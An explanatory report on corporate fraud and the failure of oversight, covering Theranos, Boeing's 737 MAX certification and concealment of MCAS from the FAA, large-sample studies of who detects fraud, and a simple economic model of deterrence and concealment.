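Holmes and Balwani told investors that Theranos would take in more than $100 million in 2014. Its revenue from operations that year was little more than $100,000. An ordinary auditor should have noticed that customers were paying far less than the revenue Holmes claimed for earlier years, unless someone had forged the evidence, as happened at Wirecard. But an audit of the accounts would not have checked whether the Edison's blood tests were accurate.

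Private companies are still subject to laws against fraud. Holmes's jury convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of defrauding three of them, but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. Balwani's jury convicted him on every count. In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals court upheld both convictions and the sentences of more than 11 years for Holmes and almost 13 for Balwani. Holmes asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). Faheid reported in *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026) that she is due to move in August 2027.

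## Boeing's 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, had let Boeing, the largest US maker of airliners, use its own staff for much of the inspecting. In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused new flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly.

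The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, using about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Transportation Department's inspector general and an international panel of aviation experts agreed with its main point that key FAA staff did not understand the software they were certifying.

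### What the software did

Boeing gave the MAX larger, more efficient engines to compete with a new Airbus. Because the 737 sits low, engineers had to mount the engines higher and farther forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. In a steep turn that pilots fly for certification, the control column went slack when it should have resisted smoothly. Boeing first tried small metal vanes on the wings. When these didn't solve the problem, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

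In the first design, MCAS acted only when it detected both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a strong g-force. Test flights then showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where g-forces are weak. In March 2016 the program's two leaders, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign. Engineers dropped the g-force condition at low speed and let MCAS move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The stabilizer's nose-down limit was just under 5 degrees, so two commands in a row could use up nearly all of it.

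After the redesign, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to set off MCAS. The MAX had a sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. Pilots could move the stabilizer back with switches on the control column, but five seconds after they let go, MCAS could push the nose down again. It did so more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

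Pilots could stop MCAS by cutting electrical power to the stabilizer. A crew on the same Lion Air aircraft had done this the day before the crash, on the advice of an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The captain of that earlier flight did not mention it in the maintenance log.

Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign. Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded the finding in at least six versions of an internal document. Teal told the House committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know about this test, and did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

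### How delegated certification works

The FAA has used manufacturers' employees to check compliance for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. A manufacturer's engineers know the product best, which is also one reason AI developers do most of the testing of their own models. For a new aircraft, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer proposes how it will show that each part of the design meets the FAA's rules.
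2. The FAA decides which findings to keep for itself. It is supposed to keep those on new or safety-critical features.
3. The manufacturer's engineers carry out the tests and analysis.
4. On delegated items, an "authorized representative", an employee of the manufacturer who acts for the FAA, decides whether the evidence shows compliance.
5. The FAA reviews some of this work, choosing items according to risk, and issues the certificate.

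Boeing paid, promoted and supervised its roughly 1,500 authorized representatives. The FAA had appointed such engineers individually and dealt with them directly until it phased in a new system between 2005 and 2009. Under the new system it authorized Boeing as an organization, and Boeing appointed the representatives and put its own managers between them and the FAA. The FAA hoped the change would spare its experts from handling so many inquiries. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that engineers used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

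The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, including about two dozen engineers, or roughly one engineer for every 60 representatives. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities found that the office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft program, and that some of them were new engineers with little experience.

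In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including safety documents related to MCAS. Boeing had not classed MCAS as safety-critical, so the rule that should have kept MCAS with the FAA did not apply.

### What the FAA was told about MCAS

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but in June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, an older 737 function that also moves the stabilizer automatically. They worried that presenting MCAS as a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed with the decision.

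Boeing later told the House committee that the meeting had only decided to keep using the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that the meeting's record restricted the name to internal use. Describing MCAS as part of the speed trim system was technically accurate, but it drew attention away from what was new.

The redesign of 2016 mattered more. Boeing did not give the FAA certification documents on the changes, including MCAS's much greater power to lower the nose, as the inspector general found and AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported. The FAA's certification engineers did not hear about the changes, although its flight-test staff did, according to Courthouse News (2020). The House committee traced who knew what in three FAA offices:

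| FAA office | Its job on the MAX | What it knew about the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Setting pilot training | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Overseeing delegated work | Nothing until after the first crash |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Flight testing | Its test pilots knew but did not tell the other offices |

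According to AIN (2019), the international panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because the agency knew too little about the system and had only "limited involvement". The FAA had also assigned too few specialists to the MAX, Insurance Journal (2019) reported.

Boeing kept important facts from two FAA offices, while a third had those facts but did not recognise what they meant for the other two. Better communication inside the FAA could have got the facts to those two offices even if Boeing had said nothing more.

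### How MCAS disappeared from the pilots' manual

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing agreed to a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided whether to require simulator training, Boeing announced that pilots would not need it.

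On March 30, 2016, hours after Boeing approved the redesign internally, its chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the Aircraft Evaluation Group to let Boeing remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS activated only in rare high-speed maneuvers. The House committee could not establish whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request. That August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training that it estimated would take about two hours.

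Boeing admitted what happened next in the statement of facts attached to its 2021 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. In November 2016 Forkner noticed MCAS acting at low speed in a MAX simulator, and he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man corrected the Aircraft Evaluation Group's misunderstanding, and in January 2017 Forkner reminded the group to leave MCAS out of the training material. The group's final report on training, published that July, did not mention MCAS, so most pilots first learned of the software after the Lion Air crash.

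### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, at the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Among respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Leverkuhn and Teal said they knew of the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant issue.

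The survey showed that representatives felt pressure, but not how many had signed a false finding. The committee's examples mostly involve representatives who saw a problem and did not tell the FAA. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight, one raised concerns about repeated activations and faulty sensor data. Boeing's test pilots discounted these concerns, and the company made minor adjustments after finding "No real requirement violation". At least four representatives knew about the test pilot's ten-second reaction.

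Another representative agreed to Boeing's decision to wait until 2020 to fix a warning light that did not work on more than 80% of the MAX fleet. The light was meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings. Boeing had discovered the fault in August 2017 but did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash, over a year later.

The committee acknowledged that some of this silence did not break FAA rules. Representatives had to judge whether a design complied, but no rule specifically required them to report a concern that colleagues had dismissed. People inside Boeing who objected knew about a danger but had no clear way to make anyone act on it. Boeing's procedures also limited their direct contact with the FAA to technical questions, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review said prevented "free communication" of concerns.

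### FAA managers who overruled their engineers

FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's own engineers. On the MAX, engineers feared that fragments from an exploding engine could cut the cable that controls the rudder. In 1989 a similar failure had disabled the controls of a DC-10, which crashed in Sioux City, Iowa, killing 112 people. At least six FAA specialists refused to accept the MAX's design, and a review panel agreed with them in January 2017. The responsible manager decided that the FAA had followed its procedures and the aircraft complied with regulations, against the recommendations of at least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts.

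Boeing removed copper foil that protected the wing fuel tanks of another airliner, the 787, from lightning. It had built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before it asked the FAA to approve the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing refused. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

Managers may overrule engineers for good reasons, and neither of these decisions contributed to the MAX crashes. But an earlier dispute suggests that the engineers' judgment deserved more weight. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague had proposed a steel enclosure for the 787's lithium batteries, but managers left the decision to Boeing, which did not use one. The FAA grounded the 787 after two battery incidents in January 2013, then required an enclosure like the one its engineer had proposed.

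In a survey from 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the wider safety staff took part, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Still, managers who accept a manufacturer's argument over the objections of most of their own experts come close to knowingly going along with the manufacturer. The Aircraft Evaluation Group, in contrast, was deceived by Boeing.

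### What the FAA knew between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA could no longer claim that it didn't know about MCAS, and it had the power to ground the aircraft immediately.

| Date | What the FAA knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | A bad sensor reading could force the nose down repeatedly | Told pilots how to respond, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft |
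| December 2018 | Without a fix, the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, with over 2,900 deaths | Let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software |
| December 2018 | Boeing had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign | Did not find that this broke its rules |
| March 10, 2019 | A second MAX had crashed | Grounded the fleet three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted |

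The estimate of 15 crashes covered decades of flying by a growing fleet, so it did not predict another crash within months. The FAA was relying on pilots to follow its instructions until the new software was ready, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding the plane. But this plan required pilots to react quickly, and the FAA had already learned that Boeing's assumptions about their reactions had not held. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House committee in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

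The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the redesigned MAX. The new software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the column. The FAA required simulator training when it let the MAX fly again in November 2020.

### Boeing's account and the acquittal of Mark Forkner

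In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years. They blamed two technical pilots for the deception and said senior management had not facilitated it.

Forkner was the only person to stand trial. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022 a jury in Texas took less than two hours to acquit him of fraud. The verdict did not undo Boeing's admissions, but it fits the view that knowledge of MCAS was scattered across Boeing and that nobody who dealt with the FAA had all of it.

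Boeing also maintained that it had followed the rules. It told the House committee that it had not been required to share the documents containing the ten-second test. After the inspector general's first report, the company said it had made "robust improvements" to the flight controls, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). That report (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020) was only a timeline and contained no recommendations. Two senior House Republicans said in a statement published by AJOT that it showed the FAA had followed its process. In a fuller review in February 2021, the inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that its weaknesses had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS.

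The evidence against Boeing's top leaders is strongest for the period after the first crash. In November 2018 the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, approved a press release calling the MAX "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC said he knew by then that an internal review had found a safety problem with MCAS. In 2022 he paid $1 million and Boeing paid $200 million to settle, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Boeing's directors had dismissed him in December 2019. Shareholders sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. A Delaware judge let the case proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

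As at Volkswagen, nobody has established that top leaders planned the deception. A company can mislead its regulator without such a plan if its schedule and sales contracts reward everyone for keeping a change small.

### The safety record of delegation

Delegation has a strong safety record. In the 20 years before the Lion Air crash, the rate of passenger deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95%, and US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. Manufacturers did most of the certification work for much of that time. In 2018, four of them approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. A special committee that the transportation secretary appointed found the certification system effective and supported keeping delegation. The committee reported in January 2020, and the FAA responded with a plan that May, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

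This record makes it hard to argue that delegation itself is reckless. But it also reflects better pilot training, air traffic control and maintenance, and many of the aircraft in service dated from before the FAA's new system. The 787 and the MAX both went through the new system, and the FAA grounded both. Two aircraft are too few to show whether the change caused the problems, but they are a reason to doubt that the older record is good evidence of the new system's safety.

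Ending delegation would also require the FAA to compete with Boeing and its rivals to hire many more engineers. The better-supported criticism is that the FAA delegated findings on a new system that could take control from the pilots, and left the people making those findings dependent on Boeing's managers.

### The 2020 act and the door plug

In response, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each authorized representative, and may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions behind them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including on systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The act protects direct contact between representatives and the FAA, makes it an offense to interfere with their work, and protects whistleblowers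 at manufacturers.

These rules address the main failures with MCAS, but Boeing still employs the representatives. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganized the management of the representatives and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. The panel found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

By then another accident had exposed a different weakness. On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair rivets and put it back without its four bolts, and Boeing had no record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing for inadequately training and overseeing its workers. It also criticized the FAA for failing to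 make Boeing fix repeated problems with its records of parts removal. The act's rules on design findings could not have prevented this, because the design was sound but the factory had not followed it.

The accident happened two days before Boeing's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire. In May 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. In 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending. Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed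 to keep the public safe, but that he had no authority to block it.

### Delegation in 2026

Boeing still certifies much of its own work, and in May 2025 the FAA renewed its authorization to do so for three years. The FAA had taken back the final safety checks on new planes, starting in 2019 for the MAX and 2022 for the 787. Since September 2025, Boeing's representatives and FAA inspectors have done those checks in alternating weeks, which lets the FAA regularly compare the two groups' findings.

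Pressure on representatives continued after the reform. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the representative had found that the plane did not meet the standards.

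## What large samples of fraud cases show about detection

Investigators examined Enron, Wirecard, Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing closely because each became a public scandal. Their inquiries show how checks fail, but not how often. Calculating a failure rate would also require counting the frauds that boards and auditors stopped early, which rarely become public, and those that nobody has found.

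This selection also makes it hard to tell which warning signs matter. Suppose half of all large companies have directors who skim their board papers. If skimming does no harm, about half of the companies that collapse in scandal will have such directors too. Someone who reads only about the scandals will often find careless directors and may blame them.

Hindsight adds to the problem. Investigators know which document turned out to be important, but Enron's directors saw the slide warning of "accounting scrutiny" among many other papers. EY heard in 2016 that a Wirecard manager had offered a bribe, but auditors also hear false rumors about honest clients. An inquiry into one company can't show how many similar warnings elsewhere were false alarms.

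Studies of hundreds of cases help with some of this, especially when they include companies where no fraud came to light.

### Who brings frauds to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) began with 2,171 US class actions filed on behalf of shareholders from 1996 to 2004. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops sharply, so the list probably misses few large frauds but includes many weak claims. The study kept only suits against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and excluded those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. A few more exclusions left 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, since almost none of the companies admitted wrongdoing.

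The researchers read about 800 news articles per case to identify who had set events in motion. For Enron they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, whose letter had stayed inside the company. They then set aside the cases in which the company itself had revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. That left 152:

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
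|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Press | 13% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for health care or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the press's share rose to 24%, while the auditors' fell to 7% and the SEC's to 6%. Reporters seem to concentrate on the biggest frauds, which make the best stories.

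Some of these shares are uncertain. Short sellers rarely identify themselves, so the researchers credited them whenever bets against the company had been unusually high in the three months before the fraud became public. The share for employees may be too low, because some may have secretly tipped off reporters. At Wirecard and Theranos, reporters relied on insiders.

Employees come across evidence of fraud in their work, while outsiders have to look for it. Auditors also have good access, but they have a reason to keep quiet. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the time it came out, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed by someone else. The first figure is based on only about 16 auditors, and some of them may have resigned. Among employees who exposed a fraud and gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure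 or had seen their duties change significantly.

Auditors can be useful despite their low share of detections, because samples of fraud cases don't include those that never happened because an auditor persuaded a client to correct its accounts before publication, or because an auditor's presence deterred a finance director from cheating.

### Estimating how much fraud goes undetected

The collapse of Arthur Andersen gave the same researchers a way to estimate how many frauds never come out. About a fifth of large listed US companies had to find a new auditor at short notice. Reporters, short sellers and the new auditors had reason to look hard at these companies, even those that had done nothing wrong. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before the end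 of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more likely than other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If both assumptions hold, the rate of discovered fraud among Andersen's former clients is the true rate of fraud for all large companies. Dividing the rate of discovered fraud among the other companies by this true rate gives the share of frauds that normal scrutiny catches.

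Take restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Leaving out clerical errors, 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients had to restate, or 14.4%. Among the 2,404 others, 117 did, or 4.9%. Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so ordinary scrutiny caught about one violation in three. The researchers repeated this for three other measures. The counts below follow from the totals and ratios they published:

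| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients | Other companies | Share normally caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Fraud that an auditor exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |
| Shareholder lawsuits for securities fraud | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |

Dyck and colleagues combined the first two measures for their best estimate, because a new auditor is well placed to find accounting problems but not, say, a price-fixing deal the company hid from its shareholders. The result was 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45.

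The last step is to estimate total fraud from the fraud that came to light. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later led to a serious lawsuit. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that come to light, gives an estimate that about 10% of large companies were committing fraud, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The same calculation for accounting violations gives 41%, but many of those would be too minor to call fraud.

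The 10% estimate combines a count of lawsuits with a detection rate from other kinds of misconduct. With the detection rate for lawsuits, 0.47, the estimate would be about 7%. Using the other rate is reasonable, since extra audit scrutiny would have missed many of the frauds that lead to lawsuits, but that choice accounts for nearly a third of the 10% estimate.

### What could make the estimate wrong

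Andersen's conduct at Enron gives reason to doubt the first assumption, that its clients were no more likely than other companies to break accounting rules. If they had been 50% more likely, the restatement figures would mean that normal scrutiny caught about half of violations, not a third. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, including two scores that predict manipulation from a company's published figures, and Andersen's clients looked no worse than others. Leaving out companies in Texas, where Enron was based, hardly changed the results. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny should have faded, the two groups had similar rates of restatements and SEC enforcement. Lawsuits were still somewhat more common among Andersen's former clients, but the gap could easily have been due to chance.

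If the second assumption is wrong and some frauds at Andersen's former clients also stayed hidden, there was more undetected fraud than the researchers estimated. About a quarter of those clients kept the same audit partner, who had moved to a new firm. Other companies also came under more scrutiny after Enron, which would narrow the gap between the groups and make the estimate too low. For these reasons the researchers call 10% a lower bound.

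But the estimate is a lower bound only if the first assumption holds and the extra discoveries were real. Accounting involves judgment, and a new auditor afraid of sharing Andersen's fate might have made clients restate figures that another careful auditor would have accepted. The method would count those restatements as hidden violations that the new auditor had detected. Auditors had also exposed only 21 of the frauds, which is another reason for caution.

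The estimate has also changed over time. In an earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014) concluded that only a quarter of frauds were detected and that one large company in seven was committing fraud. In a survey by other researchers, finance chiefs estimated that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. Another researcher's model implied that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. Much of the difference comes from how broadly each study defines misconduct. It is fairly safe to say that most frauds at large US companies around 2000 went undetected, but the exact share is uncertain, and these figures cannot show whether it has changed since.

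### What fraud examiners report

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys fraud examiners every two years. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, and employees provided more than half of the tips. Internal auditors found 15%, reviews by managers 13% and external auditors about 2%, although an outside firm audited the accounts of 83% of the victims. The typical fraud lasted a year before anyone found it.

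These figures look much worse for external auditors than those from the lawsuits, but the two samples cover different kinds of fraud. ACFE counts only frauds that people commit against their own employer, such as sending false invoices or stealing stock. False accounts, the main problem at Enron and Wirecard, appear in just 6% of its cases. The median loss was $104,000, too little to matter in a large company's accounts, so an auditor could do the job properly and still miss a fraud of that size.

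The way ACFE collects cases also affects the results. Examiners volunteer to take part, and each describes the largest case they recently finished in which they were reasonably sure who was responsible. Most work inside a single organization, and only 2% are external auditors. A fraud that the chief executive had kept from the company's own investigators would not be in the data.

Although the two samples cover different companies, crimes and countries, both point to employees as a major source of detection. That is a concern for any company that replaces many of its staff with AI. The survey also suggests that seniority protects offenders. Victims let 12% of the owners and executives go unpunished, compared with 2% of ordinary employees, even though the senior offenders' frauds had a median loss of $475,000, more than nine times the figure for employees.

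### How often senior leaders take part

Most accounting frauds that the SEC pursues involve the chief executive or finance chief. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, studied all 347 companies that the SEC accused of such fraud in enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007. COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations, paid for the study. The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%.

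The 89% figure is probably too high for fraud in general. The SEC cannot pursue every case it hears about, and may prefer those with a senior culprit and strong evidence. Most of the people it names settle without admitting or denying guilt. False accounts also pass through the finance chief, who is responsible for them, but a false emissions test may not. The figure therefore applies much better to Enron than to Volkswagen or Boeing. Even so, it supports the auditing profession's view that management override is a central risk.

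Beasley and colleagues also asked whether companies with weak boards were more prone to fraud. They matched 203 of the fraud companies with 203 others from the same stock exchange and a similar industry, most of them close in size, and found few differences:

| | Fraud companies | Similar companies |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who also worked for the company | 30% | 25% |
| Directors with no disclosed ties to the company | 60% | 63% |
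| Directors with accounting or finance expertise | 11% | 9% |
| Companies that disclosed deals with insiders or their relatives | 79% | 71% |
| Companies that changed auditor | 26% | 12% |

The gap in the first row is less than half a seat on a board of eight. The gap was no longer statistically significant for frauds that began between 2001 and 2004, but the study had only 52 pairs from those years and could easily have missed a real difference. The fraud companies even had slightly more financial experts on their boards.

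Changing auditor was the clearest warning sign, but a company might change because it wants a more compliant auditor or because the old one has become suspicious and quit. A change is also weak evidence of fraud at any one company. Suppose 100 companies in 1,000 are committing fraud, and 26% of them change auditor, compared with 12% of the honest ones. Then 26 fraudulent companies and 108 honest ones would change, so about four out of five that changed would be honest.

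### Executives who owe their jobs to the chief executive

The number of independent directors may not show what makes a board weak. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014; final version 2015) looked instead at the share of top executives and directors appointed during the chief executive's tenure. Where this share was higher, fraud was more likely, detection was less likely, and chief executives were more likely to keep their jobs after a fraud was discovered.

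A chief executive who plans to cheat might fill the company with loyal people, in which case the appointments would be a symptom of the fraud and not a cause. To address this, Khanna and colleagues looked at changes caused by deaths. When an executive or director dies, the chief executive may get to fill a vacancy that has nothing to do with any plan to cheat. When a chief executive dies, the successor starts out with colleagues someone else chose. The link between appointments and fraud remained when the researchers relied on these changes. They also used the remoteness of a company's headquarters for the same purpose, which is less convincing because outsiders may watch remote companies less closely anyway.

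Ties from a shared school, club or former employer mostly had no significant effect on detection or on whether a chief executive survived a scandal, but the evidence on such ties is mixed. *CEO-Director Connections and Corporate Fraud* (Kedia and Prabhala, 2010) found a link between such ties and fraud, though the nature of the link depended on where the connection came from.

Khanna and colleagues found that, of the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee helped offset the danger from the chief executive's appointees. This is some of the better evidence for independent directors, although Enron's audit committee shows that an independent committee may still do little.

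### Rewards, audit rules and the limits of correlation

The evidence for paying whistleblowers comes mostly from US health care. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. The government pays many medical bills, so health care workers are more likely than most to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they adjusted for differences between industries. Successful claimants in their sample received $46.7 million on average. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), an earlier version of the study, found no increase in frivolous suits.

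By contrast, the researchers found no sign that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's whistleblower protections had led more employees to come forward. They had only about two years of data after the act, so they could have missed a slow effect. Still, a promise of protection may not persuade employees to come forward if they expect to be forced out anyway.

Auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after US standard-setters approved stricter rules in October 2002 on how auditors should look for fraud. But Andersen had also just collapsed, and Congress had created a new regulator for auditors. Comparing the periods before and after cannot separate the effects of these events, or show whether the improvement lasted once auditors were less afraid.

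Even a small reduction in fraud would have justified the cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Dyck and colleagues estimated that fraud cost shareholders of US listed companies $254 billion in 2004, and that complying with the act cost $19.9 billion a year. Cutting the share of companies committing fraud from 10% to 9% would have saved about $25 billion. They did not establish whether the act achieved this reduction.

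Comparing companies can also no longer show whether having an audit committee helps, because by the time of COSO's 2010 study nearly all companies had one, with or without fraud. In COSO's previous study, of frauds from 1987 to 1997, a quarter of the fraud companies had no audit committee, and most of the committees met about once a year, according to the Journal of Accountancy (1999).

In other comparisons, the problem is that organizations with one good practice tend to have others. ACFE compared organizations with and without each of 18 safeguards, and all 18 were associated with smaller losses and faster detection. A code of conduct was among the four with the largest differences. Most employees rarely read the code, so it probably doesn't have such a large effect by itself. More likely, well-run organizations have codes of conduct along with many other things that limit fraud.

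Correlations like these can still help investigators decide where to look first, and they can rule out some strong claims, such as that auditors and the SEC find most frauds. They are much weaker evidence about what would happen if the rules changed. Almost all large companies choose and pay their own auditors, so even a complete record of past frauds could not show whether auditors chosen and paid by someone else would find more. Answering that requires an experiment that randomly assigns inspectors to different arrangements.

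## Models and experiments on inspectors paid by those they inspect

Economists ran an experiment of this kind with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010. How far its results apply elsewhere depends on why an inspector would file a false report. Economists have studied that question with simple models of a company's leader, an inspector, and the owners or regulators who rely on the inspector. The examples of these models below use invented sums of money.

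### When cheating pays

Suppose a leader gains G by cheating. An inspector catches the cheating with probability p, and the leader then pays a penalty F, which includes handing back the gain. A leader who cares only about the expected amount of money will cheat if

G > p × F

If the gain is $10 million and the penalty is $40 million, cheating pays as long as the chance of detection is below 25%. At 30%, the expected penalty is $12 million, which is more than the gain, so the leader stays honest.

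A government can deter cheating by raising either the chance of detection or the penalty. Raising the penalty looks cheaper, since it requires no more inspectors. But the formula treats the chance of detection as fixed, and determined leaders work to lower it. Suppose that every $1 million spent on concealment halves the chance of detection:

| Spent on concealment | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Leader's expected profit |
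|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 30% | $12 million | −$2 million |
| $1 million | 15% | $6 million | $3 million |
| $2 million | 7.5% | $3 million | $5 million |
| $3 million | 3.75% | $1.5 million | $5.5 million |
| $4 million | about 1.9% | $0.75 million | $5.25 million |

The leader does best by spending $3 million on concealment. If the penalty doubles to $80 million, the leader still cheats, because another $1 million of concealment offsets the increase and leaves an expected profit of $4.5 million. Cheating would remain profitable until the penalty reached about $1.8 billion, 45 times the original.

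Large companies have a further advantage if concealment costs them no more than it costs small ones. With a gain of $100 million and a penalty of $400 million, the leader would spend $6 million on concealment and expect to keep about 92% of the gain, compared with 55% in the smaller case.

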